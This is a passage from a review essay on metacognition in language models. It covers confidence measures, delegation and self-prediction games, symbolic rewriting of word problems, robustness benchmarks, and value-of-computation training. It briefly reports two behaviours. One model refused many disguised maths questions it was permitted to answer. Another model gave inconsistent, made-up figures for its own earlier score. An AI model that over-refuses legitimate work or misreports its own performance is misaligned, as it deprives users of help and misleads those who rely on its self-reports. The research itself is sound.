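If the listener's ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, the M-ratio is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the original decision. The ratio can exceed 1, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the ratings reflect extra information. For example, a listener might press the wrong button and notice immediately.

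The division is meant to remove the effect of skill, but may not do so completely. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that recent work challenges the view that the M-ratio is independent of skill and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence. It still recommends meta-d′ for AI systems whenever researchers can use it.

Cacioli argues that they often can't. An open-ended question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't offer a choice between two options, so there is no d′ to calculate. Researchers can force the method to fit by treating right and wrong answers as if they were trials with and without a tone. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence scores, which pushes the M-ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli had used this approach in an earlier version of the paper. The July 2026 version instead measures how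 much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once you know the confidence:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

The numerator is the information that confidence provides about correctness, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about correctness. The ratio is 0 when confidence provides no information about correctness and approaches 1 as confidence comes closer to predicting it perfectly.

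The revision also overturned one of the paper's main findings. Earlier versions reported that, among four small open models, the less accurate ones had more informative confidence. But the automatic scorer often missed correct answers inside longer sentences, and it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers overall. With better scoring, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −0.80 on one set of questions and zero on the other. With only four models, even a correlation of −0.80 could easily be due to chance.

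Informative confidence is useful for selecting answers. When Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma had the least informative confidence of the four models, but it still ended up ahead of Llama because it was more accurate to begin with.

### Predicting success before and during a task

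In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman (not the co-author of Ackerman and Thompson) traces research on models' confidence back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Kadavath and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. They also found that models could distinguish questions they answered correctly from those they didn't.

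Much of the later work asked models for their confidence after they had answered. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked beforehand, which is closer to a judgement of solvability. Their first experiment used 1,140 Python programming tasks. The prompt warned that failing the task later would have serious consequences and asked how likely the model was to solve it in one attempt. The model attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden chain of thought before estimating its chance of success.

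Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models generally did no better. The exception was Anthropic's Claude family, in which the more capable models were less overconfident and tended to be better at separating the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, as measured by AUROC.

A second experiment tied the prediction to money. The model received nine successive offers of work, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code, and it could decline any of them. The prompt included the results of earlier contracts. Since half of the tasks were solvable, a model that accepted everything would break even on average, and one that predicted perfectly would average 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting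 about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious, but not better at telling which tasks it could do, since its AUROC didn't improve. All the models' estimates stayed above 50%, even though they could do only half of the tasks. But Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were close to rational given those estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts above some confidence threshold and declined the rest, so the main weakness was in monitoring rather than control.

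The design doesn't establish what the models were monitoring. Most models were given tasks drawn from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. A model could therefore do well by judging how hard a task is for language models in general, without knowing anything particular about itself.

The third experiment had models attempt 499 real software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. The models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new estimate after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would eventually solve, which raised their AUROCs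 at first, but their confidence then rose gradually on the tasks they were failing. According to Ackerman and Thompson, people's intermediate confidence also tends to rise as they work.

Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so these results may not hold for current ones.

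### Answering, delegating and withdrawing

Models are trained on text in which many people describe how sure they are, so a model could produce a plausible confidence statement without monitoring its own reasoning. Christopher Ackerman therefore adapted methods from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure.

In the Delegate Game, the model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming for the highest team score. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions and the teammate's results, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is. Ackerman had already tested each model on the game's questions. A model that monitors itself well should answer the ones it got right in that test and delegate the others.

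A model could also delegate whatever looks difficult, which requires no self-knowledge. To allow for this, Ackerman used partial correlations to measure how closely getting a question right earlier was related to choosing to answer it, after accounting for factors including topic, question length and, for some questions, human ratings of difficulty. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was only 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

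That figure may understate the ability, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Ackerman also compared the decisions with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the answer options. On this measure, the best model reached nearly 0.5. Newer and stronger models tended to do better on both measures.

The models often used surface cues badly. Nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. The models' explanations for their choices weren't much help either. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up its own score on the earlier questions,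 putting it at 22% in one explanation and 64% in another.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, also by Cacioli, uses the simpler choice of keeping or withdrawing each answer, and also lets the model bet that the answer is correct. The Battery has 524 questions in six areas, including attention, number comparison and learning rules about made-up words. Its main measure is the withdraw delta:

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

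Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average of the 20 models, at 39.4 points. Four of Google's Gemini models and one Qwen model kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, though almost all were correct. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six trick questions about made-up words wrong, and kept and bet on every one of those answers.

The Battery describes the Gemini pattern as consistent with monitoring without control. But a model that detects its errors and keeps its answers anyway gets the same delta as a model that detects nothing, so the delta can't show whether monitoring or control is failing.

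Some of the deltas are also based on very few mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93.0 points on the number questions, but it got 97.7% of those 88 questions right, so it made only about two mistakes. Its average delta over the other four tasks is about 26 points.

Accuracy and sensitivity look roughly unrelated in the Battery's results, where the correlation between accuracy and average withdraw delta was 0.16. The Battery nevertheless describes the two rankings as "largely inverted", and some models' ranks do differ sharply. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for sensitivity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for sensitivity. The Battery also cites the inverse ranking among four small models as independent support, but Cacioli has since withdrawn that finding.

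A sixth task tested decisions made in advance. The model could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which the Battery counts as a failure to regulate its behaviour. That seems too harsh, because Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, and taking a hint raises the expected score only when the model's chance of answering correctly without it is below 50%.

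### Knowing which answer one would give

A model could predict that it is likely to be right without being able to predict its answer, much as people can be sure they know a name they can't yet recall. Christopher Ackerman used the Second Chance Game to test whether models can predict their own answers. The model is given a question from an earlier test and told that its previous answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The prompt doesn't show that answer, so to succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and choose something else.

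Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording of a prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version in which the prompt said that the earlier response had been lost in transmission, and calculated the lift:

lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

For example, if a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, the lift is 30/80, or 0.375. A model that changed every answer in the game would have a lift of 1. Many recent models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

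A positive lift could also come from guessing at random, picking an implausible option, or making the choice noisier. Ackerman checked for each of these in the 12 models that provided token probabilities. For example, a model that avoids its usual answer should tend to fall back on its second choice from the earlier test, while one that picks implausible options should not. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's models had been unusually reluctant to delegate in the other game, so success at one task doesn't seem to guarantee success at the other.

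### Does confidence depend on how you ask?

One objection to all this work is that a model's stated confidence may depend on the question format as much as on its uncertainty. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested this by changing the scale. When they asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100, the three numbers each model gave most often made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

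A scale from 0 to 20 worked better, raising the M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made the results much worse, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, most replies were still multiples of five and up to 21% fell well outside the permitted range, so the models were evidently choosing numbers partly out of habit.

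These M-ratios warrant some caution because Dai and Wang calculate d′ from the confidence scores, which looks like the practice Cacioli objects to. However, meta-d′ was also higher on the 0–20 scale for every model, so the improvement doesn't depend on dividing by d′.

The choice of scale matters less for comparing models. GPT-5.2 had the highest M-ratio and Qwen3-30B the lowest on every scale that Dai and Wang tried. Confidence scores may therefore be poor evidence of how well a model monitors itself in absolute terms, but may still be useful for telling which of two models does so better, at least when the gap is large.

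In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked whether "confidence" is the right word to use in the prompt. After each answer, they had 12 models rate several things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, their ability and the effort the task required. Across 38 tasks, effort and ability ratings often predicted failure at least as well as confidence ratings did. Effort was most useful for tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better for tasks that involved recalling facts.

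The best of seven ratings for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 AUROC points, depending on model type and task difficulty. This probably overstates the benefit, because the best rating was picked after seeing the results and so can't do worse than confidence. But effort also added information when Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined it with confidence, especially for open models. So a model may have useful information about its errors even when its confidence fails to predict them.

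Barkan and colleagues have a partial reply to the objection. The models' estimates predicted well which contracts they accepted, so the estimates can't be arbitrary. But the prompt asked for the estimate and the decision in the same reply, so a model could have chosen the decision to match the number it had just written.

Another reply is to avoid asking for a number. Christopher Ackerman compared models' decisions in the Delegate Game with the same models' stated confidence. In most cases, the decisions were more closely related to entropy than stated confidence was, and less closely related to how difficult the question looked, which suggests that the game is the better test of monitoring. But models' decisions can also reflect habit. Some models hardly ever deferred to the teammate, even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly.

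## Meta-reasoning as reducing a problem to its symbols

In 2023, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used "meta-reasoning" to mean reducing word problems to symbols. They were responding to a limit of demonstrations, the worked examples commonly put in a prompt to teach a model a new type of problem. A prompt has room for only so many demonstrations, and each one adds to the cost, so they can't cover every story that might appear in a question. But a huge number of stories reduce to a small number of patterns. If a model can turn each story into its pattern before solving it, a few demonstrations may be enough.

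### From words to symbols

Wang and colleagues call the rewriting semantic resolution. It replaces two kinds of expression. Entities are the people, things or quantities in a question, and each one gets a letter of the alphabet. It doesn't matter which letter an entity gets, as long as no two entities in the question share one. Operations are the words that define an entity's state or change it, and they get one of six symbols:

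| Symbol | Examples of words it replaces |
|---|---|
| = | have, is |
| → | infer, mean |
| + | get, buy |
| − | lose, sell |
| × | per, each |
| ÷ | divide, split |

If Q is the set of all meaningful expressions in English, the two mappings are:

f_entity: Q → {A, B, …, Z}

f_operation: Q → {=, →, +, −, ×, ÷}

Both are many-to-one, since Q is endless and the sets of symbols are small.

In one demonstration, a florist has 37 roses, sells 16 and then picks 19 more. The rewritten question sets A = 37, B = 16 and C = 19, and includes the instruction to subtract B from A and then add C. The working is then (37 − 16) + 19 = 40.

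Rewriting questions by hand is slow, so the model has to learn it by imitating the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues combine rewriting with a chain of thought in two ways. In the "completely-serial" form, which they used for arithmetic, the model rewrites the whole question and then solves it. In the "crossly-serial" form, which they used for the other standard reasoning tasks, the model rewrites one step, solves it, and moves on to the next.

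The main example is a square dance problem. Alice starts with Helga as her partner, Bob with Ophelia, and Claire with Sam. Bob and Alice switch partners, then Claire and Bob, then Claire and Alice. The task is to work out who Bob is dancing with at the end.

The dancers become A, B and C, and their first partners become 1, 2 and 3. Each switch then exchanges two numbers:

| | A (Alice) | B (Bob) | C (Claire) |
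|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B and A swap | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C and B swap | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C and A swap | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Bob ends with 3, which stands for Sam. The same steps would also solve two other demonstrations, one about friends trading books and one about footballers changing positions.

### The results from 2023

Wang and colleagues first ran a pilot to see whether rewriting questions makes them easier. They rewrote 100 questions from GSM8K and 100 from MultiArith, a simpler set of arithmetic problems, and gave both versions to GPT-3. With a chain of thought, accuracy rose from 41% to 97% on GSM8K and from 70% to 100% on MultiArith. Without one, it rose only from 28% to 31% on MultiArith and fell from 22% to 13% on GSM8K. Three human volunteers also answered the rewritten questions faster.

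In the main experiments, the model did the rewriting itself. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for two OpenAI models, each given demonstrations of either an ordinary chain of thought or the symbolic method:

| Task | text-davinci-002, ordinary | text-davinci-002, symbolic | ChatGPT, ordinary | ChatGPT, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 91.7 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 98.7 |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 81.3 | 86.6 | 93.9 | 98.0 |
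| Joining the last letters of words | 59.0 | 86.0 | 80.2 | 92.4 |
| Tracking coin flips | 97.2 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Working out who is lying | 92.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 99.2 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.1 | 98.8 | 58.0 | 90.8 |

The models date from 2022 and 2023, so these figures are out of date. The gains were very large for tracking swaps, the task that includes the square dance, but only three to five points for arithmetic. The main experiments don't include GSM8K, where the pilot had shown the largest improvement.

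The method did need fewer demonstrations. On the seven-object tracking task, text-davinci-002 gained 39.6 points with one demonstration instead of three. The method was also more accurate on long problems. Wang and colleagues used demonstrations with at most three reasoning steps, then lengthened the test questions one step at a time until the model failed. Accuracy with an ordinary chain of thought dropped sharply beyond three steps, while accuracy with the symbolic method stayed near 100% on the lying and swapping tasks.

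At least one of the correct answers came from faulty steps. In one example that Wang and colleagues present as a success, Alice and Bob switch partners, then Claire and Bob, then Bob and Alice. The model got the first switch right but replaced the other two with Alice and Claire, then Claire and Bob. It also wrote that they were swapping books, a detail from one of the demonstrations. The answer was correct only because both sequences happen to end in the same arrangement.

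### Does the rewriting do the solving?

An obvious objection is that the rewriting already solves much of the problem. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, A + B = 110 and A = B + 100 only restate the question, but the arithmetic demonstrations also list the operations in the order that gives the answer. In one of them, Alyssa picks 25 limes, Mike picks 32 limes and Tom picks 12 plums, and the task is to find the number of limes. The "simplified" question is an instruction to add the first two numbers, with the third labelled a useless constant, so only 25 + 32 is left to compute.

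People rewrote the pilot's questions, so the 97% probably shows mostly that GPT-3 could do sums once told which sums to do. When the models had to do the rewriting, it became the main source of errors on arithmetic problems. Wang and colleagues traced 85% of text-davinci-002's remaining mistakes on MultiArith, and 68% of those on AddSub, to the rewriting step.

The best reply is the result on the swapping task, where the method helped most even though calling Helga "1" doesn't carry out any of the swaps. None of the remaining errors came from the rewriting. Wang and colleagues suggest that names and other details interfere with long chains of reasoning, which seems plausible for this task.

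Separating the two steps is also useful because a model may be much better at one than the other. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests them separately. If Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, the model has to write the expression 12 × (50/60) in one test and give its value in another. In a third, x and y replace the numbers in the story, and the model has to write x × (y/60).

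Without a chain of thought, the Llama and Qwen models in the study were better at finding the expression than at calculating its value. Writing out their reasoning raised accuracy on the calculation by an average of 58.7 points across four models, but by only 6.7 points on the version with letters. This fits the odd result in Wang and colleagues' pilot. Rewriting a question doesn't make the arithmetic easier to do in one go, so GPT-3 had little to gain from rewriting without a chain of thought. The fall from 22% to 13% is only nine questions out of 100, so it could also be due to chance.

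Another objection is that the method only suits problems whose wording doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues accept this, and say it may be a poor fit for commonsense questions, where the answer depends on what the things in the question are. Many arithmetic, logic and record-keeping problems meet the condition, but someone still has to decide which words matter, and that can take knowledge of the world. For example, "lose" usually means subtraction, but if Tom lost three marbles and has five left, you need addition to find how many he started with.

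The last objection is that "meta-reasoning" is the wrong name for semantic resolution. Grading and self-monitoring both examine a piece of reasoning, but semantic resolution rewrites a question that nobody has reasoned about yet. Choosing a good representation could count as control in Nelson and Narens's sense, since it directs one's later reasoning, but I don't think the method as tested qualifies, because the model rewrites every question as the demonstrations show without judging whether it needs to. A model that decided when to use symbols would be choosing a method, which is a different meaning of "meta-reasoning".

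### Changing the names and numbers

If a model works from the pattern of a problem, changing the names and numbers shouldn't affect its accuracy much. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) tested this by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did.

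They also added irrelevant remarks to the questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this cut accuracy by up to 65%. The models turned words into operations, as semantic resolution requires, but didn't check whether the problem needed those operations.

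Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-examined the part of the evidence that came from changing names and numbers in the questions. They reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. They found a significant change in accuracy for only eight models. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

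That considerably weakens the original claim, but the other 12 models may still have been affected, because a test based on 100 original questions can miss a small drop. Długosz and colleagues also didn't retest the irrelevant remarks, which had caused the largest drops.

The remaining drops seemed to have different causes. For gemma-2b, a small Google model, the drop disappeared when the demonstrations listed the known quantities and the target before the solution, which is close to what Wang and colleagues recommend. For Microsoft's phi-2, it disappeared only when the model wrote a program and left the arithmetic to a computer. Llama-3-8B did much worse when it had to follow a new format and often gave no answer.

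Writing a program is a stricter kind of translation into symbols, but in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a method that solved problems by writing code was the least robust on GSM-Symbolic. If the model translates the question wrongly, the computer runs the wrong program, whereas a model reasoning in words may still reach the right answer.

### Training a model to abstract

Wang and colleagues relied on demonstrations, but later researchers have trained models to abstract. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, cite earlier evidence that models are poor at learning abstract reasoning from examples in a prompt. In their method, a parser replaces the useful numbers in a question with labels such as in0 and in1. The model then reasons in ordinary sentences that use the labels, a script extracts the formulas, and an equation solver puts the numbers back and computes the answer.

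The model first learns from worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and receives rewards. One reward is for a correct final answer. The other measures how close the model's formula is to the expected one:

reward = r_max × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer formula)

The edit distance is the number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one formula into the other. If the right formula is out0 = in0 + in1 and the model writes out0 = in0 − in1, one of the five symbols is wrong, so the answer gets 80% of the maximum score.

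On GSM-Symbolic questions with new names and numbers, the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved from 34.0% with an ordinary chain of thought to 44.6%. The strongest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved less, from 87.7% to 90.2%, and its score on the 100 original questions fell from 95% to 91%. That drop accounts for much of the narrower gap between its scores on old and new questions. Gao and colleagues suggest that the training reduces overfitting to the originals, which the model may have seen before. On a separate test with distracting information, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.3%.

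They also tried removing parts of the method. Having the model do the jobs of the parser and the solver made little difference. But when the models had to write the formula directly, without the sentences around it, accuracy fell to 23.1% for the small model and 69.3% for the large one. The models seem to produce symbols more reliably when they write them alongside ordinary language, which supports Wang and colleagues' decision to mix the two.

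In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), small models with four to eight billion parameters still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Training them on the logical relations in a problem gave scores 8 to 10 points higher than training them on full chains of thought.

### Symbols inside the network

A model might also reduce a problem to its pattern internally, without writing any symbols. Cheng and colleagues looked for this in Llama-3 8B, using short problems that differed in a word such as "buys" or "eats". The choice between plus and minus appeared around layers 13 and 14. In layers 15 and 16, the numbers reached the position where the model would write its answer, and the calculation began at about layer 18.

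They then copied the internal state from a problem whose answer was x − y into the model while it solved one that required 5 + 3. When they did this at the right layers, the model's preferred answer switched from 8 to 2, even when the two problems told unrelated stories. The model must therefore have represented subtraction in a form that didn't depend on the wording. This is quite close to the many-to-one mapping Wang and colleagues wanted models to write out, though these problems had only one or two steps.

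*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found a related process in the larger Llama3-70B. Early layers turn words into abstract variables based on how the words relate to each other, middle layers use the pattern in those variables to predict the next one, and late layers turn the predicted variable back into a word.

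In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to continue patterns. For example, a network given "cat dog cat" and then "sun moon" should continue with "sun". To test whether a network had learned the abstract rule, they replaced its internal representation of one rule with that of another and checked whether its answer changed to follow the second rule.

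With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, the answer changed in only 5% of cases, even though the network was solving the task. With ten rules it changed in 95%, and with two rules but at least 500 words it changed in nearly all. Even a simple network without attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words, learned the abstract rule when the data were varied enough. In training, at least in these small networks, variety seems to produce the abstraction, whereas Wang and colleagues had treated the endless variety of wording as an obstacle to learning from a few demonstrations. However, Li and Webb reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama3-70B.

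### What newer models can do

The strongest models now seem to need little help separating a problem from its wording. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised questions from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, without changing the mathematics. Some disguises altered the words, for example by replacing "least" with "most" and defining the change in the prompt. Others scrambled the text, such as by writing it backwards or in a zigzag. All eight models handled the altered words relatively well.

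Across all 13 disguises, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some smaller open models, which did worst on scrambled text. Claude 4.6 Opus's accuracy fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled questions. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these questions as attempts to trick it.

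*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports a different weakness, using the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. The stronger models largely coped with changes of format and meaning, but they often failed to decline questions that had no valid answer, especially those with an impossible premise. Suppose a boy has three apples and eats five. In symbols this is 3 − 5 = −2, which is valid arithmetic. The premise is impossible only because the numbers count apples.

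## Deciding whether more thinking is worth its cost

Russell and Wefald treated each piece of thinking as an action that uses time and computation. In their theory, a rational agent should keep thinking only while it expects the improvement in its decision to outweigh the time and computation used, and meta-reasoning means deciding whether to continue.

Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, states the rule as a procedure for a game-playing program. The program repeatedly runs the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost, until no computation's expected benefit exceeds its cost. Then it plays the move that looks best.

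### The value of computation

Russell and Wefald called the quantity in this rule the value of computation (VOC). De Sabbata and colleagues write it like this:

VOC(c, b) = E[ max E(U(a′) | b′) − max E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(c)

Here c is a piece of thinking, and b and b′ are the agent's beliefs before and after it. U(a) is the utility of an action a, meaning how good its outcome would be. The second "max" term is the expected utility of the best action given the agent's current beliefs. The first is the expected utility of the best action after the thinking, when a different action, a′, may look best. The agent can't know in advance what it will conclude, so the outer E averages over the possible conclusions. The last term is the utility the agent gives up by thinking.

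Suppose you can choose between a sure option worth 60 and a risky one that is worth 90 or 10 with equal chance. The risky option is worth 50 on average, so without further thought the sure option is better. Now suppose you can work out what the risky option is worth before choosing. Half the time it's 90 and you take it, and half the time it's 10 and you take the 60 instead. That gives you (90 + 60)/2 = 75 on average, a gain of 15. The extra thinking is therefore worthwhile if the time and effort it takes reduce your payoff by less than 15.

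If the sure option were worth 95, finding out would be worth nothing, since you'd take the 95 whatever you learned. In this theory, thinking has value only if it might change what you do. Russell's program therefore saves work by ignoring any line of play that can't change which move looks best.

### Looking one step ahead

In that example a single check is enough, but most thinking takes several steps. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines the value of a computation more fully, as the expected improvement from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. You would therefore have to plan all the later steps to value the first one properly.

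Russell and Wefald's usual shortcut was to value each step as if the agent had to act immediately after it. This can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the sure option is still worth 60, but the risky option is worth 100 if two facts both hold and nothing otherwise. Each fact has an even chance of being true, and checking one costs 2. If you check one fact and it holds, the risky option is worth 50, still less than 60. One check can't change your choice, so by the shortcut it isn't worth making.

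But if you check the second fact whenever the first one holds, you find the 100 a quarter of the time and take the 60 otherwise, for an average of 70. Checking reduces that by 3 on average, because half the time you stop after one check. The shortcut therefore leaves out a gain of 7 over taking the 60 without checking.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that whenever thinking should continue under the one-step rule, it should also continue under the best possible rule. But the one-step rule often stops too early, because changing a decision can take more than one computation.

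Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already called the one-step assumption "untenable in general". Their program for the board game Othello still used it, and soundly beat alpha-beta, a standard search method, while examining far fewer positions. Russell's later version could examine the replies to a move one at a time instead of all together. Against an alpha-beta program looking six moves ahead, it won six games out of eight and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a very small sample, but the sixty-fold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

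The size of the reasoning step being evaluated matters even more for a language model. One more token rarely changes an answer by itself, so a model that estimated the benefit of each token separately would nearly always stop immediately. It makes more sense to estimate the benefit of a paragraph or a whole chain of thought.

Hay and colleagues also found that the average number of computations under the best rule is at most the gain from perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the first example that gain is 15, so if each check cost 3, the best rule would make at most five checks on average.

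If the evidence stays balanced, a perfectly rational agent could keep thinking for longer than the decision is worth. Suppose it runs simulations to learn whether an option succeeds one time in three or two times in three, and the alternative succeeds half the time. After one success and one failure, it knows no more about which rate is right than when it started, so if another simulation was worth running then, it still is. The tokens a model has already used on a problem are therefore no reason for it to stop.

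### The cost of deciding how much to think

Estimating the value of more thinking also takes thinking. Someone who has just answered "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle could check the answer faster than they could estimate how likely it is to be wrong, how likely a check is to reveal the error, and how long the check would take. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) adds that if an agent should weigh the time and computation its reasoning takes, it should also weigh the time and computation that this weighing takes, and so on without end.

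The practical solution is to make the upper level use so little computation that nobody needs to account for it. The one-step shortcut does this, and Russell and Wefald also worked out parts of the calculation in advance so that the program could quickly estimate the value of a computation during a game. Another way is to have the agent learn when to stop. Callaway and colleagues describe thinking as a sequence of decisions in which the agent either performs another computation or stops thinking and acts. A learning algorithm can then look for a good policy, as it would for a game.

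Russell and Subramanian ask which program would do best overall, given the machine it runs on and the situations it will face, rather than whether an agent thought for the right length of time about one decision. They call such a program bounded-optimal. It can follow crude rules without justifying them as it runs, provided no other program would do better. Training a language model to think for a sensible length of time follows much the same logic, because the developers search for a good policy once, before anyone uses the model.

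### From the formula to a training method

De Sabbata and colleagues turned the value of computation into a reward for training. They treat the whole chain of thought as the piece of thinking, and measure its benefit by how much likelier it makes the right answer:

reward = log P(answer | question, chain) − log P(answer | question) − γ × length of chain

Both probabilities come from the model being trained, so the method doesn't need a second model to judge the chains. The constant γ sets the size of the penalty for length. In the current version of the paper, length is the number of tokens. The first version used the logarithm of that number, which De Sabbata and colleagues described at the time as more stable and more effective. With the logarithm, going from 10 tokens to 20 adds the same penalty as going from 100 to 200, while with the plain count the second increase adds ten times as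 much.

For each training question, the model writes four chains. The researchers score them, keep those with above-average rewards, and fine-tune the model on what they kept. Suppose a model gives "five cents" a probability of 0.2 when it has to answer the bat-and-ball puzzle at once, and suppose γ is 0.01 per token (a figure chosen only to keep the sums simple). Four chains might then score as follows, using natural logarithms:

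| Chain | Tokens | Probability of "five cents" after it | Gain | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 80 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| C | 150 | 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| D | 30 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

The average reward is 0.25, so the model would train on A and B. Chain C leads the model to assign the highest probability to the right answer, but it is too long to be worth it. Chain D is short but doesn't help.

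This reward measures the benefit of thinking afterwards, using the right answer, whereas Russell and Wefald's agent estimates the value of computation before it thinks. The trained model doesn't have the right answer when someone uses it, so it has to rely on what it learned in training about which kinds of question benefit from a long chain of thought.

The main comparison was with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), an earlier method that also trains a model on its own chains of thought but selects them only for correctness. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% accuracy across school science, common sense, GSM8K and logical deduction after the new training, compared with 61.9% after STaR. It also used about a third fewer tokens per question, 146 instead of 215. Both methods beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

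### Does the model adapt, or just write less?

A model could use a third fewer tokens by deciding well when to think, or by making every response a third shorter. To tell which, De Sabbata and colleagues split the test questions into easy ones, which a model could answer without a chain of thought, and hard ones, which it couldn't. A model that adapts its thinking to the question should save the most tokens on the easy ones. The split is slightly imprecise because many of the questions are multiple-choice, so some "easy" answers must have been lucky guesses.

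| Model | Training | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions | How much shorter on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 195 | 128 | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Value of computation | 145 | 72 | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 202 | 129.5 | 35.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Value of computation | 139 | 89 | 36.0% |

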